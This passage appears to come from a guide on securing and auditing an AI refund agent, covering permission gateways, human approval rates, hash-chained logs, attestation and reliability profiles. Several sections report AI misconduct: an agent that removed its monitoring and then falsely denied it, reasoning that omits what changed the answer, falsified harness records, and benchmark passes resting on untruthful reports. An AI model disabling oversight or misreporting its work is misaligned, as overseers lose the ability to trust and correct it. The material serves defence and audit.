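P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

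The proofs concern only the last term. If the order database has lost the record of a refund, even a flawless gateway will allow a second refund. The shop therefore has to test both the rule and the data it checks.

### Measuring a boundary

Six measures cover most of what the shop needs to know. The last column shows invented results from a month-long trial of the refund agent.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
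|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Refunds the gateway approved ÷ all refunds in the payment account | 398 of 400 |
| Wrongly allowed | Forbidden test requests allowed ÷ forbidden requests sent | 1 of 60 |
| Wrongly refused | Legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests sent | 6 of 200 |
| Unused permissions | Permissions never used ÷ permissions granted | 7 of 10 |
| Time to revoke | Time from revocation to the last call that succeeds | 9 minutes |
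| Approval quality | Planted wrong proposals that staff reject ÷ proposals planted | 15 of 20 |

The tester has to measure coverage from the payment account, because the gateway's log can't record payments that bypass it. Two refunds in the trial have no matching approval. They might be harmless payments that staff made by hand, or the agent might have a way to issue refunds without going through the gateway. The tester should trace both before launch.

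To find wrongly allowed requests, the tester sends calls straight to the gateway, without the model. Useful tests include $100.01, a negative amount, 100 in another currency, an expired token, another customer's order, eleven refunds of $99, and two refunds of $60 sent at the same instant. A rule produces the same result whenever the request and the records are the same, so variety matters more than repetition, except in tests of timing. For the same reason, one wrongly allowed request in 60 is a gap that an attacker can use every time, rather than a 1.7% risk, and the shop has to close it.

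Wrongly refused requests are ordinary errors that take staff time to sort out. If each one takes two minutes, a 3% rate adds an hour of work per 1,000 requests. To measure the rate, the tester should use requests from real customers' messages, because invented ones tend to be tidier.

Unused permissions add risk without any benefit. In the trial, the payment key permits ten operations, and the gateway has used three. The shop can remove the other seven, except any needed for rare events such as reversing a mistaken refund. A permission that is in use can still be much too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed it to run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

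To measure the time to revoke, the tester withdraws the agent's access and keeps sending valid requests until they stop working. Many services verify a token's signature themselves without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but they may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If an agent with a token for all orders pays out $100 every ten seconds, it could pay out $5,400 in nine minutes. A token for a single order with a $100 total can cost the shop at most $100, so narrow tokens make slow revocation much less dangerous. Neither Progent's evaluation nor Anthropic's study reports revocation times, so the shop has little to compare its nine minutes with.

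### How well people approve actions

The value of human approval as a control depends on whether people read what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a programming session, Anthropic replaced one of the ordinary requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

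Anthropic tested its automatic check, a model that classifies commands, on the same dangerous commands. It blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that people had approved. People caught only 6 that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the automatic check alone.

The study has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to explain easily, and the decline over a long session fits what NIST calls consent fatigue, which it compares to attacks that bombard people with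 login requests until they approve one.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The classifier is a model that missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it isn't a reference monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The sensible arrangement is to use fixed rules for limits that can be stated exactly, a classifier for commands too varied for rules, and human review for the few decisions that deserve it.

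People may also review an agent's requests more carefully when it asks less often and covers more in each request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they caught a mistake, but the rejections still suggest that people read the plans.

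For the refund agent, this means asking staff about refunds above $100 and leaving the rest to the gateway. The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the card as the gateway will use them, because the agent's summary could be wrong. The approval should cover exactly those details, so the agent can't change the amount afterwards. The shop can keep planting wrong proposals in the queue, as it did during the staged release, and compare the share staff catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

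### Do tight limits make agents useless?

One objection to permission limits is that they make an agent less useful, because each limit closes off some of the ways it could reach a goal. CaMeL's 29 completed tasks out of 97 support this objection. So does users' tendency to remove limits that interrupt them, which also removes the protection. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data, and experienced users grant even more freedom.

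How much legitimate work permission limits block depends heavily on the agent's job. A general assistant might need almost any tool, and nobody can list its legitimate actions in advance. The refund agent needs three tools and handles one kind of request, so precise limits block little of its legitimate work. Progent's results also suggest that rules about tool arguments block less legitimate work than blunter rules do. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before a task begins. Agents using that defence completed fewer tasks, and more attacks against them succeeded.

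The shop can also measure the trade-off. Suppose that out of 1,000 refund requests a month, 850 are for $100 or less and 950 are for $150 or less. Raising the limit to $150 would save staff 100 reviews a month and increase the largest possible loss on an order by $50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes mistakes with refunds of that size, which the shop can estimate from its reliability tests.

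Limits can make an agent more useful because people can leave it to work alone. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automatic check completed about 25% more code changes. Users who chose to adopt it may already have been more productive, so the check may account for only part of the difference.

### When a permitted action is wrong

No boundary of this kind can detect when a permitted action is the wrong one. A refund of $80 to a customer who is owed $50 passes every check at the gateway. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from what Progent defends against, giving the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to favour one product over other valid choices.

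CaMeL has a similar gap. Even when outside text can't add new steps to a plan, it can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. The refund agent's plan might be to pay if the item arrived broken and refuse otherwise. A customer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken then gets the refund without the agent breaking any rule.

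*The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems failed on much the same few cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker has changed. The agent does what the user asked, with data the user told it to use. The paper attributes these failures to a limit on what tracking the origin of data can achieve, rather than to a weakness in any one design.

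The shop can reduce the problem by giving the agent fewer decisions. Instead of accepting an amount from the agent, the payment tool could accept an order number, an item and a reason, then calculate the refund from the price the customer paid. The agent could no longer pay $80 for a $50 item. It would still have to judge whether the lamp was broken, so the shop would still need to rely on its reliability tests, a photograph from the customer and random checks of past refunds.

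## Recording and proving what an agent did

Random checks of past refunds depend on the records kept for each refund. Suppose a customer complains in June that the shop refunded only $50 for an $80 lamp in March. To settle the complaint, the shop has to establish what happened, which version of the agent handled the request, and why it chose $50. A log of events can show what happened, and signed records of the software can show which version acted. The reason is the hardest to establish, because the easiest evidence to get is the agent's own explanation, which may not be accurate.

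### What a trace has to link

Many harnesses save a trace for debugging, but it may leave out details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how complete a record is. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required details kept for each recorded action. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries and replies has full coverage and low fidelity. One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If no entry records approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether staff approved the refunds above $100, however many other events it contains.

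For a refund, the trace has to link five things:

| Link | Entry for the $80 refund on order 4417 | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A logged-in customer asks for $80 for a broken lamp | Web server |
| Authority | Token for order 4417, up to $100, valid for ten minutes; refund policy version 12 | Authorisation server |
| Information read | The order record and the customer's photo | Harness |
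| Tool call | Refund $80 to the original card; the gateway allows it | Gateway |
| Effect | Payment of $80, with a payment reference | Payment service |

All five entries carry the same reference number, so staff can join them later. The trace should also include failed attempts. If the agent first proposed $150 and the gateway refused, a log without the refusal would make the run look like an ordinary $80 refund.

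PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), represents such links as a graph whose nodes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use or produce data) and agents (the people or programs responsible). A PROV "agent" can therefore be the customer as well as the AI. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends the standard with nodes for prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. With such a graph, staff can trace the $50 payment back to a tool run, then to the model call that informed it, and then to the prompt, which might contain an out-of-date price. They can also follow the links forward from the bad price to find other refunds it affected.

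Souza and colleagues applied the model to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses how to print each layer and each choice affects the next. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV also has no direct way to record that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The graph can show that the agent read the photo before it paid, but not that the photo supports the claim that the lamp is broken.

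### A tamper-evident log for one refund

Suppose the gateway collects the five entries in one log file. Anyone who can edit the file could change $80 to $50 without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint.

Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, then

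*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, includes the entry's number in the calculation and writes every entry in one standard format, so that the same content always gives the same fingerprint. For the refund, with invented and shortened fingerprints, the chain looks like this:

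| *i* | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests $80 for order 4417 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Server issues token for order 4417 | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Agent reads order record and photo | b05a | 21f9 |
| 4 | Gateway allows refund of $80 | 21f9 | e84d |
| 5 | Payment service confirms $80 | e84d | 39c2 |

If someone changes entry 4 to $50, a program that recalculates the chain gets a fingerprint other than e84d and reports the first mismatch at entry 4. If someone deletes entry 3, the entry numbers skip from 2 to 4, and entry 4 refers to a fingerprint that is no longer there.

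Anyone can calculate a hash, so a person who changes entry 4 can also recalculate the fingerprints of entries 4 and 5, and the new chain will pass the check. Digital signatures prevent this. The gateway signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An editor without the private key can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries.

Signatures don't protect the log from whoever controls the key, which may be the shop itself. They also don't show whether entries are missing from the end. Entries 1 to 3 form a valid signed chain on their own, so someone who saw only those would not know that a payment followed.

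An outside checkpoint deals with both problems. Every hour, the shop sends the latest entry number and fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as its auditor, who saves them with the time. If the auditor holds "entry 5, 39c2, 14:00", the shop can't later present a log that ends at entry 3 or contains a different entry 5. A timestamping service can sign the fingerprint and the time, but a receipt that only the shop keeps is weaker, because the shop could discard it with the old log. New entries are unprotected until the next checkpoint, which in this case is up to an hour away.

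*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes putting the checkpoints on a blockchain. They need to be kept where the operator can't change them, and for a small company, sending them to an auditor may be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an outside party of some kind, anyone relying on the log still has to trust the operator.

| What happens | Hash chain | With signatures | With outside checkpoint |
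|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone without the key rewrites the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone with the key rewrites and re-signs it | Missed | Missed | Detected, up to the last checkpoint |
| Someone removes the latest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected, up to the last checkpoint |
| The software writes a false entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
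| The software never writes the entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These protections slow an agent too little to justify leaving them out. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, a gateway that checks each tool call and writes signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

### Events that never reach the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log can't establish its own completeness, although suppliers sometimes describe signed logs as complete. For example, an agent might make two refunds in a month, both approved by staff. Or it might make the same two refunds and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log. The entries, signatures and checkpoints would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. But the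 claim that staff approved every refund is true only in the first case, so the log alone can't support it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to its harness, then made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

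Harnesses also lose events without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar kind of rejection happened in 19 of 28 runs. The saved records contained nothing false, but a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing.

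Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could no longer identify them with both versions side by side, so clumsier changes would be easier to notice.

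A second record, kept outside the harness, worked far better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed, then compared this log with the harness's own record. Events that appeared only in the log had been omitted from the harness's record, and events that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. In a test with rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

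A shop will probably need to tune the comparison before it gets results like that. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers exempted more of the text that a harness legitimately writes itself. A model that knew the rules also got 35 fabrications past the check by repeating genuine sentences. The researchers then allowed each item in the ledger to account for only one item in the record. This rule caught all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

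Dai and colleagues also used a language model to assess 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model, from another company, gave the same result. A business that wants independent evidence will probably have to arrange it itself.

Where the second record is made also matters. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The log of model traffic repeated the error because the model had received the false result. The log of programs exposed the error in all 11 cases because it included the test program's exit code, which showed the failure.

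### Matching payments to the log

The shop can check the log's refund entries against the payment service's ledger, which it already used to measure the gateway's coverage. Suppose the ledger shows 1,000 refunds from the agent's account in a month. For 990 of them, the log has an entry with the same payment reference, order and amount, and with a valid authorisation from before the payment. The matched share is 99.0%, which leaves ten refunds to investigate.

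This is a count of every refund in the month, so the shop shouldn't treat the missing 1% as an acceptable error rate. The ten missing refunds could be the ten largest, so the report should also give their total value. Each log entry must match no more than one payment, because otherwise a duplicate refund would match the first refund's entry and go unnoticed.

Every completed refund in the log also needs a matching entry in the ledger. If the log lists 993 completed refunds and only 990 match the ledger, three customers may have received emails about refunds that were never paid.

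Unmatched refunds can have innocent causes. In a hypothetical case Zhao uses, a company's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. People also use the account, so the records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth. Giving the agent separate credentials, which the shop needs anyway for its permission limits, would show whether the agent or a person acted.

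Zhao recommends that, before anyone looks at the evidence, a company settle the policy and its version, the actions and period to check, the records to use and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "A person approves every large refund" is too vague to check. A better claim is that, as version 12 of the policy requires, every refund above $100 from the agent's account in March had staff approval for that order and amount, and the authorisation server recorded each approval before the payment.

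The auditor can then find the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single $140 refund without an approval contradicts it, provided the server's approval log is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every large refund to an approval and show that the payment ledger lists all such refunds. In all other cases the claim is undecidable. For example, if the shop lost an hour of approval records when it moved the server, a $140 refund from that hour may have been approved, so the auditor should not report a violation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires an audit system to distinguish a missing record from an action that never happened.

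A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window isn't enough to support this claim. The agent's software records the click, so that record is no more independent than the rest of the log.

### Which software was running

If the log confirms that the agent paid $50 for the $80 lamp, the shop needs to know which configuration the agent was running. Each run should therefore record the versions of the model, harness, instructions, tool descriptions and gateway rules. Published documentation may not help much. Zhao notes that NIST's July 2026 draft templates cover only datasets and models, and leave whole systems to future work.

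Signed records of how the software was made are stronger evidence than a version number, because someone can change the harness without changing the number. With in-toto, an open framework for such records, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as review, build and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. A program then checks that the right people signed and that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If someone swaps the harness between review and packaging, the fingerprints won't match.

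SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can rely on the record of a build. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's instructions from accessing the signing key, which makes the record much harder to forge. The grade applies only to the build process, so a harness can have an accurate level 3 record even if reviewers approved it with a serious mistake.

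Build records identify the software the shop meant to install. To find out what a machine is actually running, the shop can use remote attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about the software on the machine. RFC 9334, an internet standards document from 2023, names the three parties. The attester is the machine that supplies the evidence, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

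1. When the machine starts, its firmware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A security chip stores the fingerprints.
2. The authorisation server, which is the relying party, sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
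4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those in the signed build records.
5. If everything matches, the authorisation server issues the refund token.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement from before the machine was compromised.

The statement covers only what the hardware measured. If the harness loads its instructions from a file after the machine starts, that file needs its own fingerprint. An attacker can exploit a fault in the approved harness without changing the original fingerprints. The shop also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. An agent with perfect attestation can still make a bad purchase, because attestation establishes only which software ran.

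### Models behind a provider's interface

The shop can attest its own machine, but a rented model runs on the provider's. When the shop sends text to a named model, the provider might change a filter, add instructions or pass the request to another model before returning a reply. Anthropic openly does the last of these in its fallback arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1.

To attest the model, the provider would have to run it on hardware that supports attestation, including the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, and give customers fingerprints to compare. A fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would let the shop confirm, without seeing the weights, that it is using the same model it tested. It wouldn't show how the provider trained the model. A single request may also pass through several machines, and each would need its own attestation.

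Without the provider's cooperation, the shop has weaker options. It can request a fixed, dated version of the model, save the model name returned with each reply, and run the same test requests every day. These tests can reveal a large change in behaviour but may miss a small one, because results normally vary between identical runs.

Some providers store copies of their customers' requests and the model's replies. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their own ledger exactly. Such copies are good evidence of what the harness and the model exchanged, because the company that operates the agent can't alter them. However, the shop still has to trust the provider about which model produced the replies.

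If the logs are gone, the text itself may still show which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. With all identifying information removed, agent-level accuracy fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for alternative methods. The pattern has to be added as the model writes the text, so a company that rents its model would need the provider's help.

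### Why the agent's explanation isn't the record

If staff asked the agent why it refunded $50, its answer would be weak evidence, like the Replit agent's explanation that it "panicked". Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That text is better evidence because it can influence the action, but it can leave out important causes.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used cues such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, yet the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models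 trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These numbers show that fluent reasoning can omit the factor that changed the answer. Current models may do this more or less often, so the numbers don't measure how often the refund agent's reasoning is misleading. The reasoning is still worth saving. If the agent writes that it will ignore the refund policy, staff should investigate, though the absence of such a sentence proves little.

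An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a monitoring component during a routine coding job and then falsely told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why the agents weakened their monitoring, and the false denial doesn't establish a motive. Inspecting the program is therefore a more reliable way to check that a monitor is still there than asking the agent.

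Reviewers tend to give an agent's statements too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models which of their evidence was based on something other than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. The shop should therefore label the agent's statements in the trace, so that nobody mistakes "I checked the photo" for a record that the harness opened the photo.

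Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that rationalise an outcome from explanations that can be tested. Suppose the agent says it paid $50 because the photo showed damage only to the lampshade. Staff can replay the saved request 20 times with the original photo and 20 times with a photo of a completely smashed lamp. If the agent pays $50 in 18 of the 20 runs with each photo, the photo probably didn't determine the amount. Staff can then test another possible cause, such as an old sale price of $50 in the order record. If correcting that price changes most of the refunds to $80, the old price is a likely cause, and staff can fix it.

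Replays show how a configuration tends to behave, but they don't prove what caused a particular run. They also require the saved inputs and the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time a customer complains.

### Testing the records before a dispute

The matched share shows whether the log covers real payments. A shop also needs to know whether its checks would detect tampering and whether staff could use the records to explain an old refund.

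To test detection, someone who didn't build the checks makes known changes to a copy of the system. Suppose the tester makes 40 changes, ten of each kind:

| Planted change | Detected | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 10 of 10 | Hash chain |
| Latest entries removed, rest re-signed | 10 of 10 | Outside checkpoint |
| Event never logged | 7 of 10 | Comparison with the payment ledger |
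| Invented entry | 8 of 10 | Comparison with the payment ledger |

The total, 35 of 40, would rise if the tester planted more edits and fewer omissions, so the four results are more useful separately. All five misses concern what the agent read, such as an invented entry for a photo it never opened. Reading a photo doesn't change the payment account, so to catch such entries the shop would need a separate log, kept by the system that stores the photos. The tester should run the same checks on unaltered logs to count false alarms. Zhao proposes a similar test that would also count how often an auditor correctly answers "undecidable", but hasn't yet run it.

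To test reconstruction, the shop stages 50 refunds whose details it knows in full. Later, a colleague who wasn't involved gets only the records and has to identify the requester, the authority, the policy version, the information read, the configuration and the payment. If the colleague gets all six right for 45 refunds, the success rate is 90%. The shop should score the answers against the known facts, because a confident account can still be wrong. If the policy version is missing from the records in all five failures, adding that field to the log could fix them.

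The study of the five-plane architecture used a looser criterion. In 1,000 simulated workflows, its reconstructions never ruled out an action the workflow had taken. That is useful, but a reconstruction that ruled out nothing would meet the same criterion, so a shop also needs to know how many wrong explanations the records leave open.

### Logging law and privacy

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the purposes of these logs, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after its release, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced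 a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended law on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Older guides may still give August 2026 for Annex III.

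Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. An agent that handles refunds for a shop probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses customers' credit could be.

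Article 12 requires recording, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A log that only the harness writes might therefore satisfy the article and still be poor evidence in a dispute. More detailed standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026. An international standard had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

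Better records also create a privacy problem. A full trace of the refund contains a name, an address, a complaint and perhaps a photo of someone's living room. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addresses such problems in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The law firm summary *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's logs, and that excessive logging is itself a risk. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the authority recommends limiting logs, replacing names with codes and setting retention periods.

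Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the system in *aiAuthZ* stores personal content separately in encrypted form. The chain covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, adds an entry recording the erasure, and leaves the fingerprint in place, so the chain still passes its check.

Someone may be able to recover short content, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possibility. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before taking the fingerprint, and erasing that value when it erases the content.

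Two years later, the shop could still prove that its gateway allowed an $80 refund under a valid token, but it could no longer read the customer's message or replay the decision. The shop therefore has to choose how long it wants to be able to explain refunds. If customers have six months to dispute a refund, it could keep the messages and photos for that long, then keep only the amounts, authorisations and fingerprints.

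## Turning the measurements into a decision to deploy

The shop now has a success rate, a robustness ratio, attack results, gateway tests and checks of its records. The manager must use them to decide whether the refund agent can go live, and with how much supervision. To do that, the manager needs a claim about the agent that is precise enough that the results could prove it wrong. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

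### A claim that can fail

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for such a claim. It is a working draft for banks and other financial firms, circulated for comment in September 2026. Several of its authors work with MLCommons, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. They define reliability as assurance that an agent stays within its intended bounds, which covers permissions as well as consistency.

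An Agent Reliability Profile is a short signed document about one deployment at a stated time. The deployment includes the model version, harness, tools, credentials, environment and a named owner. The maturity ladder from MLCommons (2025) rates a product on a task, whereas a Profile covers the product as one company has set it up. A supplier's test results can support a Profile but can't replace it, because the supplier doesn't know which credentials the company will give the agent.

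The claim is that the agent works reliably within a boundary, which has four parts called axes. For the refund agent they might read:

| Axis | What it describes | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it can't continue | T2: staff approve every refund and take over |
| Operating domain | The use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Requests from logged-in customers about the shop's own orders |
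| Action classes | What the agent may and may not do | May read orders, email customers and refund the original card; may not charge cards or change its own permissions |
| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | Gateway with a $100 limit per order, short-lived tokens, staff approval, signed logs |

The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software puts it into a safe state if something goes wrong. At T3 the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. The twelve action classes are ranked roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to creating other agents. Refunds count as moving funds, which Hsu and colleagues class as irreversible, so even small refunds rank high.

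Each axis leads to tests that the agent or the company can fail. The autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show staff clicking "approve" without reading. The domain claim fails if the agent carries on with a request outside its domain, such as a complaint about another shop's product. The action claim fails if the agent's credentials allow an action on the prohibited list, and the control claim fails if a documented safeguard isn't switched on.

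A Profile also lists its floors, the source of each piece of evidence, how long the claim remains valid and which changes void it. The draft has two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts. In both, the claim is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

The evidence can have three levels of assurance. For a Level 1 "asserted" Profile, the company compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. This can still reveal contradictions, such as a policy that promises read-only access while the agent's credential can also write. For a Level 2 "validated" Profile, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, "verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each axis has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

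headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an outside assessor verified the shop's gateway but the shop only asserted that staff read what they approve, the headline would be Level 1.

Hsu and colleagues report no trial results. They plan next to compile Profiles for real deployments and compare how different people classify the same agent. Until someone does this, we can't know how much effort a Profile takes or whether it predicts incidents. They say the approach could also suit other industries if experts in each one rewrite the operating domains.

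### Why floors come before averages

A floor is a minimum result the agent must reach regardless of its other scores. Under the draft, failing a safety floor blocks the Profile even if the agent's average performance is high.

An average can hide a serious weakness, as it did with the refund agent's safety score, and changing the weights doesn't prevent this. Suppose agent A succeeds on 99% of requests and its gateway blocks 95% of forbidden payments, while agent B succeeds on 91% and its gateway blocks them all. With equal weights, A scores 97% and B scores 95.5%, although a thief could exploit the gap in A's gateway repeatedly. Giving the gateway 90% of the weight puts B ahead, by 99.1% to 95.4%. Even then, nine extra points of success would make up for one point lost at the gateway. Requiring the gateway to block 100% of forbidden payments rules out A, whatever its success rate.

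Sediqin and colleagues applied an all-or-nothing rule to 84 runs that a benchmark of professional tasks had marked as passes. Each run had to clear four checks: whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether it had reported its work truthfully, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 passes, or 22.6%, cleared all four. Many of the others failed just one check, so an average would have made them look mostly sound. A pass that the researchers couldn't regrade counted as a failure, so the 22.6% is the share of passes with good evidence behind them, and some of the others may have been correct.

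Floors can reject good agents, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a good agent has a 95% chance of clearing each of seven floors. If the results are independent, it clears all seven only about 70% of the time. More runs reduce this problem, but repeating a failed test until the agent passes would also let bad agents through. Floors also can't rank two agents that both clear them, so a buyer choosing between them needs the separate scores, which Hsu and colleagues keep in the Profile without combining them.

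Choosing the numbers is the hard part, and the draft offers little help. One minimum requirement in its examples is "boundary detection above the mandatory threshold", but the draft doesn't specify the threshold. A shop has to set its own thresholds based on the losses it can bear.

### How the properties affect one another

The reliability an agent needs depends on its permissions and on who checks its work. Call a payment to someone who isn't owed a refund an unauthorised refund. Then, at most,

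expected loss per request = rate of unauthorised refunds × share that reviewers miss × limit per order

Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of 10 cents per request. For different arrangements, the table gives the highest rate of unauthorised refunds the shop can tolerate. It also gives the number of different requests the agent would have to handle without an unauthorised refund to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than that.

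| Limit per order | Review | Highest tolerable rate | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| $100 | None | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $100 | Staff catch 75% | 0.4% | 748 |
| $20 | None | 0.5% | 598 |

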